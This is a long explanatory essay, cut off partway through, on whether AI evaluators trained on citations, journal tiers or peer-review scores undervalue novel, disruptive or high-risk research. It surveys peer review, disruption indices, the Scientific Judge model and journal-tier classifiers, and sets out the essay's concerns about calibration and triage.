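# Do AI evaluators trained on scientific consensus undervalue unconventional research?

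## Background: how research is judged, and what counts as unconventional

Scientists decide what to publish, fund and build on mainly by judging one another's work, and AI systems now do part of that judging. An AI evaluator is a system that scores, ranks or reviews research papers, proposals or ideas. Some developers make one through consensus training, which means training a language model on the scientific community's past verdicts, such as reviewers' scores, the standing of the journal that published a paper, and the paper's later citations. The worry is that these verdicts may have favoured established approaches, and that an evaluator that learns to predict them will then probably do the same. Once many journals and funders rely on such evaluators, unconventional work may have fewer routes to publication or funding.

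### How scientists judge research

A journal editor who receives a promising manuscript usually sends it to two or three specialists in the field. They report on whether the work is sound and whether it matters, and the editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. This is peer review, which King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call the default quality-control standard for scholarly publishing. Reviewers seldom get paid. Much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

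Computer scientists publish many of their main results at conferences, which review thousands of papers at once on a fixed calendar. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, gave each paper three reviewers and a senior committee member in a first phase, and could reject it then if the reviews were overwhelmingly negative. The remaining papers went to more reviewers, the authors answered the criticism, and the committee discussed each paper before deciding. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, publishes its reviewers' scores and its decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. Its reviewers score papers in whole numbers from 1 to 10. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counts 36,113 ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025, and the conference accepted between 26% and 33% of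 submissions each year.

Funders have a harder job, because they must judge a plan before anyone has done the work. Typically, a panel of scientists scores the proposals, and the agency pays for those with the best scores until the money runs out.

Citations offer a way to judge a paper after publication, by counting how many later papers list it as a source. Because citations take years to build up, bibliometricians (people who study science through its publication records) usually count them over a fixed period. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013), for example, calls a paper a "hit" if its citations over eight years put it in the top 5%. Citation counts measure how much other researchers use a paper. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) objects that these counts measure popularity and need not track any change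 in what scientists believe.

Review scores, journal tiers and citation counts all record how scientists received a piece of work. The same paper can do well on one and poorly on another, so it matters a good deal which one a developer picks as the training target.

### AI evaluators in use in 2026

AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. In an experiment described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, using a code interpreter to check the mathematics and a search tool for the literature.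 It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and humans made every decision. King and Worthington, writing in October 2026, call the experiment the largest such deployment so far.

At ICLR, the AI reviews came from the reviewers themselves. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review for the 2026 conference. A program that detects machine-written text labelled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as AI-generated. This use of AI is in one respect more consequential than AAAI's, because an ordinary ICLR review includes a score that counts towards the decision.

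Conferences disagree about whether reviewers may use language models. ICLR 2026 let reviewers write reviews with them, but NeurIPS 2025, a conference of similar standing, forbade it. ICML 2026 ran two policies, one that allowed some use and one that allowed none. It put watermarks in the PDFs it sent to reviewers, detected violations of a no-AI rule the reviewers had agreed to in about 1% of reviews, and rejected 497 papers as a result. Less is known about AI use outside these conferences, though Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. Even less is known about funders, because most agencies keep proposals and reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot run the kind of count that Baumann and colleagues ran on ICLR.

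Most of this activity involves general-purpose language models prompted to write reviews. Evaluators trained on scientific consensus are a separate, more specialised group, which the next section covers.

### Normal science and paradigm change

The idea that a scientific community might resist its own best new work owes much to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a mature field works under a paradigm, meaning the shared theories, methods and model solutions that guide its research. Most scientists spend their careers on what he called normal science, using the paradigm's methods to solve puzzles that arise within it. Occasionally, they get results that don't fit the paradigm. If enough of these anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and a period of revolutionary science begins, which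 ends when the field adopts a new paradigm.

Li and colleagues give a modern example. For decades researchers modelled networks as random graphs, in which nearly every node has a similar number of links. In real networks, researchers kept finding hubs with vastly more links than the model allowed, and treated them as outliers. Then Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links. Hubs would be expected under that assumption, and the model became a foundation of network science.

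In his 1959 lecture "The Essential Tension", Kuhn argued that research needs both innovation and the tradition of normal science, and that a good scientist has to be something of a traditionalist and something of an iconoclast. He reasoned that scientists can recognize anomalies only if they have precise expectations, which they acquire through long, conventional work within a paradigm. For example, someone has to know exactly how many links a network node should have before they can recognize a hub as anomalous. But a field with only tradition would keep dismissing hubs as outliers.

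Most attempts to overturn a paradigm are wrong, and a good reviewer wouldn't treat them all as promising. Some preference for conventional work is therefore reasonable in an evaluator. The open question is whether the preference is stronger than the evidence warrants. Successful challenges are also rare. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier analysis of 335 articles that the magazine *Science* had honoured in its "Breakthrough of the Year" announcements. Of these, 77% pursued a known question in line with existing theory, and only 11% went against the prior literature. An evaluator could mark down every paper that challenges its field's theories and still recognise most of the breakthroughs on that list.

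### Novel, disruptive and high-risk research

Kuhn wrote about how whole fields change over decades, whereas an evaluator judges a single paper or proposal. A paper or proposal can be "unconventional" in several senses, and people who complain that reviewers are too conservative often switch between them.

Novel research combines ideas or sources that scientists rarely combine. In 1980, papers often cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia*, but they cited *Tetrahedron* together with *Life Sciences* far less often than expected by chance. A 1980 paper that cited both *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* was novel in this sense, regardless of its quality.

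Disruptive research is work that later papers cite in place of the work it built on. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix cited a rival model of DNA, a triple helix that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had published the same year. Later papers cited Watson and Crick instead of Pauling and Corey.

High-risk research has a large chance of failure and a small chance of a very valuable result. For example, the US National Science Foundation paid for the LIGO observatory's two enormous detectors to look for gravitational waves. They found none in their first years of observation, from 2002 to 2010, but detected one in September 2015 after an upgrade.

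Research can easily have one of these properties without the others. LIGO was an engineering gamble, but it set out to confirm a prediction of general relativity, so it did not threaten the paradigm. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers helped found computer science, yet Li and colleagues found that its seven references were ones any logician of the day would have cited: Gödel, Church, Kleene, Hilbert and some standard textbooks. A measure of unusual combinations would therefore give it a very low score. The 2001 draft of the human genome was clearly important but not disruptive, because it extended and organised what geneticists already knew.

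Across 49 million works from 1960 to 2024, Li and colleagues found that papers with more unusual combinations of references tended to be less disruptive. The relation held across fields, periods and team sizes. It also held between versions of the same paper. In 3,382 articles, revision between preprint and publication tended to add references from other fields and lower the disruption score. Li and colleagues argue that a new idea can displace an old one only if it serves the same purpose, and that ideas serving the same purpose usually come from the same field. A 2022 study of 35 million papers by Lin, Evans and Wu found the opposite, that atypical papers were more disruptive. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's choice of summary statistic, so the sign of the correlation may depend on a technical decision. Either way, evidence that an evaluator penalises novel papers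 does not show that it penalises disruptive ones, and "unconventional research" is useful only as a broad term covering both.

### Measuring novelty by unusual references

The standard measure of novelty comes from Uzzi and colleagues, who applied it to 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of references in a paper's bibliography and noted which two journals the pair came from. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in all the papers of that year. Then they shuffled the citations at random many times, keeping each paper's number of citations fixed, to see how often the pair would appear together by chance. Each pair of journals gets a score:

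z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count

A positive z means a pairing is conventional, and a negative z means it is atypical. *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* scored 21.55 in 1980, and *Tetrahedron* with *Life Sciences* scored −17.67. Since a paper has many pairs, Uzzi and colleagues summarized its distribution of scores with two numbers, using the median to measure how conventional most of its references are and the 10th percentile to measure how unusual its most atypical pairings are.

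The main finding was that papers that were mostly conventional but had an atypical tail became hits 9.11% of the time, against a background rate of 5%. The rate was 5.82% for conventional papers without an atypical tail, 5.33% for papers with an atypical tail but an unconventional bulk, and 2.05% for papers with neither feature. Judging by citations, the scientific community rewards a small amount of novelty in otherwise conventional work, which complicates any simple account of bias against novelty.

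Anyone can compute the measure on the day an author submits a paper, since it needs only the reference list. But references are a weak proxy for ideas, as Turing's paper shows. The random shuffle is also crude. It can replace a reference in quantum physics with one in entomology, so the "expected" counts are what we would see if scientists ignored disciplines when choosing references. Li and colleagues cite a study of 230,000 physics papers in which this kind of score tracked interdisciplinarity better than it tracked Nobel-winning work.

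### Measuring disruption, and how the index goes wrong

The disruption index, also called the CD index, works from what happens after publication. Take a paper P and look at later papers, usually those of the next five years. Let n_f be the number that cite P and none of P's references, n_b the number that cite both P and at least one of its references, and n_k the number that cite at least one of the references but not P. Then

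D = (n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b + n_k)

The index runs from −1 to 1. It is high when later authors cite P without citing its sources, and low when they cite both. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.96, and the human genome draft scores −0.005.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose P cites two older papers, and ten later papers touch this little network. Five cite P alone, two cite P together with one of its references, and three cite only the references. D is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. Small changes in the records can move that number a long way:

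| What changes | n_f | n_b | n_k | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| P also cites a famous methods paper, which 90 other later papers cite without citing P | 5 | 2 | 93 | 0.03 |
| The database loses P's reference list | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The database holds only one of the ten later papers, and it cites P alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The famous methods paper in the second row illustrates citation inflation. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) point out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that the average paper listed 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A longer list is more likely to include a very widely cited work, which raises n_k and pushes D towards zero, whatever the paper contributed. This distorts comparisons between decades most. Authors can also benefit from leaving out their most famous sources.

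Lost reference lists are a common data artefact. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a paper with no recorded references gets a D of exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. They opened the original PDFs for a random sample of such papers and found that 93% did contain references. They were re-examining a well-known 2023 *Nature* article by Park, Leahey and Funk, which had reported that science was becoming less disruptive. When they removed the papers that score exactly 1, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost vanished.

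That dispute continues. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that nearly 100 studies have since documented the decline, some without using citations. *Nature* published the critics' comment and the authors' reply on 12 August 2026. The comment's title, as Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) gives it, is milder than the 2024 version, with artefacts that "can partially drive" the decline. INSEAD, the business school that led the reply, reports that the decline stays large and statistically significant under the critics' own model. One can study how an evaluator treats disruptive papers without settling whether science as a whole is slowing down, by comparing papers from the same year, where citation inflation causes much less distortion. Missing references, however, can distort any comparison.

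The table's last row shows that in a sparse network with a single later paper, D can only be 1, 0 or −1. Huang ran into the problem of sparsity when he computed the index using only citations between ICLR submissions. He got scores for just 35% of the papers, and they clustered near 0 and 1. This is a problem because ICLR also has the best public review data.

D also has a fault that better data would not fix. Suppose two teams make the same discovery at once, as happened in 1974 with the subatomic particle J/psi, and ten later papers cite both announcements and nothing older. Each announcement has a D of 1. If the second team then adds a citation to the first, all ten later papers now cite the second announcement together with one of its references, so its D drops from 1 to −1, while the first stays near the top. The University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption* describes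 this problem and adds that sometimes both papers end up at the bottom.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, built an alternative called the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure (EDM). An embedding is a list of numbers that places an item on a kind of map, with related items close together. EDM follows many random chains of citations, keeping track of direction, and learns two positions for each paper, a "past" position from the papers that lead up to it and a "future" position from the papers that follow. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 0 if later work continues in the same direction as earlier work, and it grows as the two diverge. Because the chains run through many generations of citations, one stray reference has little effect, and two papers that share a discovery end up with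 similar future positions. Kim and colleagues report that EDM reliably identifies Nobel-winning papers and can find simultaneous discoveries.

EDM covered 62% of the papers in the ICLR data. Huang tested how well the measures single out the 2% of papers with the most citations from other ICLR papers, using a statistic called AUC. This is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen top paper above a randomly chosen other one. EDM scored 0.83 and the disruption index 0.60, where random guessing would score 0.5. EDM's advantage is real, but the test checks for popularity, which disruption measures were supposed to get away from. EDM also gave low marks to some admired papers because the work that followed them stayed close to the work that came before them. For example, one ICLR prizewinner on a method for generating images ranked at about the 26th percentile.

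It remains unclear how well any of these measures captures what scientists mean by groundbreaking. Li and colleagues report a survey of 20 scholars whose nominations of disruptive papers agreed well with the disruption index. Leibel and colleagues found that the index does not match researchers' ratings of their own papers, though they acknowledge that people may be poor judges of their own work. A null result on one measure should not count for much until somebody has tried another.

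### The worry as three claims

The concern about AI evaluators is usually put as a single story, but it contains three claims:

1. The community's verdicts disfavour unconventional work, beyond what its quality warrants.
2. Consensus training copies that bias into the evaluator, or strengthens it.
3. Wide use of such evaluators narrows the range of work that gets accepted.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Human reviewers might well be unfair to novel papers while the evaluators are not, if developers correct for the bias in training. Training might reproduce every preference in the data exactly and still do no harm, if the reviewers were fair.

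The third claim, correlated rejection, doesn't depend on the evaluator being biased. At present, an author whose paper is rejected by one conference can send it to another, where different reviewers may well disagree with the first ones. If both conferences use the same evaluator, a paper it misjudges is rejected twice for the same reason. This could shut out particular pieces of work even if the evaluator, on average, rated unconventional research more favorably than human reviewers do.

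## How AI evaluators are trained on the community's verdicts

Training an AI evaluator on scientific consensus requires a large number of papers with verdicts attached. Science already produces these verdicts in the form of citation counts, which databases hold for millions of papers, and journal placements, which anyone can look up. In 2026, one research group trained an evaluator on citations and another trained a set of evaluators on journal tiers. Both groups say their models learned "scientific taste". The details of the training matter because a model can learn only the preferences contained in its labels and rewards.

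### Training on citations: Scientific Judge

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a language model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. They started with 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a public server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share their work, often before peer review. Raw citation counts would have made a poor target, since older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. So they paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and labelled the one with more citations as the better of the two. They kept a pair only if it met two conditions, where c_hi and c_lo are the higher and lower citation counts:

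c_hi − c_lo ≥ 8 and (c_hi − c_lo) / c_hi ≥ 0.3

Papers with 20 and 10 citations make a valid pair. Papers with 20 and 13 fail the first condition, and papers with 100 and 75 fail the second. Applying both conditions left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

Because of the filter, two papers with fewer than eight citations each can never form a pair, so the model is never trained to compare two little-cited papers. The labels also omit the size of the citation gap, so a lead of eight citations counts as much as a lead of eight thousand. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) criticises binary citation labels for this reason. It adds that comparing arbitrary papers, instead of several ideas for the same research goal, makes the training sensitive to surface cues. The papers in each of Tong's pairs share a subfield but usually not a research question.

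During training, the model reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out some reasoning, and ends with "A" or "B". It gets a reward of 1 if it names the paper with more citations and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer each question eight times and then scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

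If six of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the correct ones more likely. The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a model that picks the right paper because it comes from a famous lab gets the same reward as one that picks it because the method is sound.

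The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data, with wider citation gaps than the training pairs. Language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule. The larger of their two main models, with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), scored 69.7% before training and 82.7% after.

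Some of that could be memory, because many of the test papers are old enough for their success to appear in the model's original training data. In one sample output, the model justifies choosing a paper about the software library Open3D by stating that the library has over 10,000 citations. A test on 904 pairs of papers from 2025 is therefore more convincing. The 30B model scored 83.1% on these, up from 71.7% before training. It scored 81.4% on the subset that appeared after its base model was released, so it can evidently forecast citations for papers it has never seen.

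But these are forecasts of early citations. Tong and colleagues counted the citations of the 2025 papers on 22 July 2026, when the papers were roughly seven to nineteen months old. Their formal definition of impact, however, adds up a paper's expected citations over unlimited time. Suppose paper A gets 40 citations in its first two years and none afterwards, while paper B gets 5 in its first two years and 1,000 over the next twenty. B has the higher impact under the definition, but a label made after two years would rank A higher, and training on that label penalises the model for choosing B. Tong and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that some "high-potential papers may receive few citations initially but become highly influential later." The problem is probably smaller for training papers from the 2000s, because those that gained citations slowly at first have had time to catch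 up.

### What Scientific Judge learned

The model isn't given authors' names, but an abstract can reveal a good deal about who wrote it. To check whether the model was simply recognising prestigious groups, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and the same quarter of the year. To check whether it was relying on fashionable topics, they built another 245 pairs with closely matching titles and abstracts. Training improved accuracy on these sets by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the model must have learned more than which people and broad topics attract citations.

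The sample outputs suggest that prestige still influences the model's choices. One example pairs Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on StructSense, an open-source tool for extracting structured information from text. The model's reasoning describes the StructSense paper as "technically strong and innovative", then picks Gemini for its "brand power, scope, and immediate impact". Another example pairs a report on the Kimi k1.5 language model with a paper containing formally verified proofs about a method for learning trajectories. The model picks Kimi, and Tong and colleagues commend the model for tracking what the community finds relevant "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". These examples are limited evidence, because a model's written reasoning isn't always what drives its answer. Both answers are correct as citation forecasts, but they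 would be much harder to defend if a journal used them to decide which paper to publish.

Tong and colleagues then tested the model on two signals it had not been trained on. It picked the ICLR submission with the better review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs, up from 76.8% before training. It also picked the paper with the higher Altmetric score, which measures attention in news, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents, in 86.3% of 599 pairs, up from 78.1%. Because learning to predict citations improved both results, citations, review scores and online attention seem to reflect a common taste.

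It's less clear how far this common taste extends. The ICLR pairs are easy to judge. For each year, Tong and colleagues dropped the papers whose reviewers were least confident and the half on which reviewers disagreed most, then kept only the top and bottom 10% by average score. The median gap within a pair is 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. If reviewers tend to split over unconventional work, this filtering removed much of it before the test. The effect of training also weakens in fields far from the training data. On 160 pairs of biology papers, training raised accuracy by only 5.6 percentage points, to 70.6%.

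The common taste could be for quality, since a clear abstract reporting a solid result on an important problem should do well with reviewers, readers and journalists alike. It could also be for fashion, since all three groups pay attention to whatever is currently exciting. The signals also influence one another, since good reviews get a paper into a conference, where more people read and cite it. If the common taste is mostly for fashion, a developer worried about citations can't avoid the problem by switching to review scores. The transfer results would look the same under either explanation, and telling them apart would require papers whose quality doesn't match their popularity.

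Scientific Judge did less well in an outside test. In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried a version of it, along with prompted frontier models, on papers from three fast-moving subfields of computer science. The correlation between the predictions and a combined measure of citations, Altmetric scores and GitHub stars was "highly volatile". Ranking all the papers in a narrow subfield is harder than telling a highly cited paper from one with less than half its citations, which likely explains a good part of the difference.

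Ding and colleagues' own method did better, with a rank correlation above 0.5 (1 would be a perfect ranking). It places papers on a map, estimates the direction in which each topic is moving, and scores a new paper by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the paper's offset from the centre of the topic. A paper offset in the direction its topic is moving scores close to 1, and one offset at a right angle to that direction scores 0. The formula therefore rewards papers for following their field, and it predicts success well in these subfields.

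Other researchers have already used Scientific Judge. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses the 30B version to compare AI-written research proposals with reconstructed proposals to the US National Science Foundation by predicting which would lead to more citations. Tong and colleagues themselves used a smaller version to train a model that generates research ideas. In both cases, Scientific Judge evaluates proposed work, although it was trained on the abstracts of finished papers.

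### Training on journal tiers: institutional traces

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to training on citations because they take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available to reviewers when they make a decision. They prefer what they call institutional traces, the record of what a field published, where, and in which tier of journal. Individual reviewers agree with one another only slightly more than chance. But Gong and colleagues argue that journals, by combining thousands of these judgments over decades, sort papers fairly consistently, and that a model can learn from this sorting what no single reviewer could put into words.

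First, experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In economics, the exceptional tier is the "Top 5" journals, including *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, while the limited tier includes *Agricultural Economics*. A language model then condensed each article into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words that leaves out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch proposes an experiment on whether applicants who list video gaming on their résumés seem less employable.

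Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned existing language models on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches per field. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a specific task.) For each pitch, the training minimises

loss = −log P(tier of the journal | pitch)

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the tier where the article actually appeared. The model writes no reasoning and simply outputs a tier. Training three models in each of the eight fields cost about $80 in fees plus 72 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, so practically any journal or funder could afford an evaluator of this kind.

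The models' test set consisted of articles published after 30 June 2025, with equal numbers from each of the four tiers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
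| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Gong and colleagues suggest that psychology ranks first because its publication conventions are the most standardised. The list of journals suggests a second explanation. The "fair" tier in psychology includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and a gerontology journal, and the "limited" tier includes *Ecopsychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*, so a model could often guess the tier of a pitch about ageing or religion from its topic, without assessing the quality of the idea. The economics results also fit this explanation. When the model assigned an article to one of the two lower tiers, which contain many specialist journals, it was right more than 90% of the time. It identified only 46% of the articles from the Top 5, which publish on all areas of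 economics.

Gong and colleagues point out, however, that the same models score close to chance before fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that surface cues don't reveal the tier, but I don't think that follows.

The untrained models had to judge each pitch's scholarly contribution without being told how the experts ranked the journals, so they could score close to chance even if the topic completely revealed the tier. A test that shortened the pitches to two or three sentences provides better evidence. The largest fine-tuned model still scored 49.2% in management, down from 55.0%. The smallest commercial model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had relied heavily on the details of the longer text.

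Management is the only field with a human comparison. Gong and colleagues recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote matched the journal's tier 41.6% of the time, against 59.2% for the best fine-tuned model. The gap is striking, but the experts had a harder task than these figures suggest. Each pitch received 3.2 expert ratings on average, so the "majority" was usually two or three people, and 31 of the 120 pitches were dropped because the vote was tied. Gong and colleagues also asked the experts a different question, "how would you rate the quality of this research idea?", whereas the model had trained on 4,479 examples of which pitches ended up in which tier. An expert who rated an idea as weak was therefore marked wrong if a top journal had published it. The experts hardly agreed among themselves, so the model's verdicts didn't contradict a clear expert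 consensus.

Gong and colleagues also trained a model only on management articles from 2015 to 2020. It scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones, so the older data preserved about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. The model trained on older data assigned "exceptional" about 50% too often, and Gong and colleagues conclude that the journals' standards rose while their underlying preferences stayed much the same. Stable preferences help anyone who wants to train an evaluator, but they would also be expected in a field that had settled into a paradigm, and the test can't distinguish a lasting sense of quality from habit.

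### Training on review scores

A third group of developers trains evaluators on the reviews themselves. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes DeepReviewer as a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 13,000 ICLR papers. ReviewRL adds reinforcement learning to the same approach. Neither can search the literature during training, which limits how well they can judge novelty. InternReviewer is trained on reviews from three conferences and learns to look up related papers as it writes. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses 4,011 submissions to ICLR 2025. Its developers matched each review with the version of the paper the reviewer had read, since authors can revise their papers in response to criticism.

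Review scores are useful training targets because they arrive within months, record a judgment of the paper itself, and, at ICLR, cover rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Journal tiers cover only published articles. But review scores don't change, so if reviewers dismiss a paper that later transforms its field, its scores will stay low in the training data even after its citations show the mistake. *ReviewGuard* (2026) tries to address this by training first on human reviews and then on later citations.

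### What "accuracy" measures

Every accuracy figure above measures how often an evaluator agrees with the community's verdict. An answer counts as correct if it names the paper with more citations or the tier of the journal that published the article, so an evaluator that correctly spots a good paper the community overlooked is marked wrong.

Two evaluators with the same accuracy, measured against the citation record, can differ widely in how often they pick the better paper. Suppose, as an invented example, that the worse paper has more citations in 15 of 100 pairs. An evaluator that always picked the better paper would have an accuracy of 85%, while one that copied the record would have 100%. An evaluator with an accuracy of 83%, about the same as Scientific Judge, disagrees with the record on 17 pairs. If these include all 15 of the record's mistakes, it picks the better paper in 98 pairs.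 If they include none of them, it picks the better paper in only 68.

For example, Scientific Judge's 30B model had to choose between OpenCIL, a benchmark and method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and an overview of YOLOv11, the latest version of a popular object-detection system. It chose OpenCIL, partly because a new benchmark and method seemed more likely to earn citations than a review of a model update. The overview had more citations, so the model's answer was counted as wrong. Many scientists would still say that OpenCIL was the larger contribution. If this pair had been in the training data, the reward would have pushed the model away from the answer those scientists preferred.

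Gong and colleagues recognise that even a perfect judge of ideas would not agree perfectly with publication outcomes, because execution, writing and luck affect where a paper ends up. They argue that this noise affects all the evaluators equally, so the comparisons between them remain valid. That holds for random noise but not for systematic preferences. If top management journals favour certain theories beyond their merits, a fine-tuned model can learn the same preference and become more accurate, while a human expert who ignores it loses accuracy. Some of the model's 17.6-point lead over the experts could therefore be learned bias, and the benchmark cannot show how much.

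Gong and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on institutional traces "may inherit documented biases toward incremental over novel work" and "toward dominant paradigms". Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, go further and object to both citations and journal decisions, arguing that these reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than the quality of the research.

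Trehan and Chopra also report results without treating the published recommendation as the right answer. They gave eight prompted models a choice between the next step recommended in a paper and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Depending on the model, it consistently chose the paper's recommendation in 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 cases and the alternative in 15.0% to 36.2%. Trehan and Chopra call consistent choices of the alternative "stable divergence" rather than error, which leaves open the possibility that the alternative was better. They don't establish which choices were better, and it's hard to see how anyone could without carrying out the research.

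### Confidence and the triage proposal

A fine-tuned model gives a probability for each tier, and its confidence is the probability of the tier it picks. The model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence match the record. The smallest commercial model was fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of about 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy across the eight fields. The most accurate model in management was much less so, with a gap of 36 points. In every field, though, the models were more confident on average when they were right. Among the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, accuracy averaged 94.6%, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology.

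Gong and colleagues propose to use this for triage. A journal would fast-track or fast-reject the papers the model is most confident about and send the uncertain ones to human reviewers. They stress that they aren't proposing to replace peer review, but a fast-rejected paper would be evaluated only by the model.

However, the model's confidence is calibrated to the publication record. If it assigns a pitch to the "limited" tier with 95% confidence, this means that articles with similar pitches have nearly always appeared in low-tier journals, not that the idea has a 95% chance of being poor. The more consistently a field has dismissed a line of work, the higher the model's confidence will be, and the less likely a human is to look at the next paper of that kind. On the other hand, triage could help an unconventional paper that the model classifies with low confidence, since it would go to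 human reviewers with more time to spend on it. Accuracy by field and tier doesn't show which of these happens more often.

The 94.6% figure also might not hold for real journal submissions. The benchmark has equal numbers of articles from each tier, all of them published somewhere, whereas journals receive many manuscripts that no journal will ever publish. Human reviewers also seem to catch things that the models miss. On the 89 pitches where the experts reached a majority, the experts, a pair of fine-tuned models, or both matched the publication record 77.5% of the time, well above the rate for either alone.

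### Models that are only prompted

Most AI reviews today come from general-purpose models that have had no such training, but in management these models still roughly reproduced the field's ranking of ideas. When Gong and colleagues had models compare two pitches directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked the one from the higher tier 77% and 79% of the time, against 84.3% for a fine-tuned model. Eleven frontier models did much worse at assigning articles to tiers, averaging 31.1%, barely better than guessing. Much of this was due to leniency. Six of the eleven never put an article in the "limited" tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in one tier. The low average therefore doesn't show that general-purpose models are freer of the community's preferences.

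Citations show the same pattern. On Tong and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% with only a prompt, 1.1 points below Scientific Judge. It may have memorized which of the older papers became famous, so its ability to predict impact could be weaker than the score suggests. Even so, a model trained on much of the internet has also been trained on a lot of text about which research people admire, so a developer can't avoid the community's verdicts merely by leaving out consensus training.

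Prompted models do less well on other tests of judgment. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), which covers 300 articles from six disciplines, Claude Fable 5 and three Qwen models scored about 20 to 33 without tools, a grade of E. Structured tools raised their scores to between 47 and 52, a D. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) compared three cheaper models' ratings of biotechnology papers with the number of patents that later cited them, and found "meaningful but limited" validity. The ratings worked best for identifying the few papers with the most patent citations and less well for ranking the rest.

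## Why training for agreement can mark down long shots

An evaluator trained on biased verdicts can copy the bias. But even when every reviewer was fair, the mathematics of training can lead an evaluator to rank a better paper below a worse one. It can underrate a paper that reviewers find strange, a project that will probably fail, or an idea that splits a field, each for a different reason.

### A shared bias survives averaging

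A simple model of a review score has three parts:

score = quality − b × unconventionality + noise

Here b is the number of points that reviewers as a group take off for each unit of unconventionality, holding quality fixed. The noise is anything specific to one reviewer on one day, such as a bad mood or a misread table.

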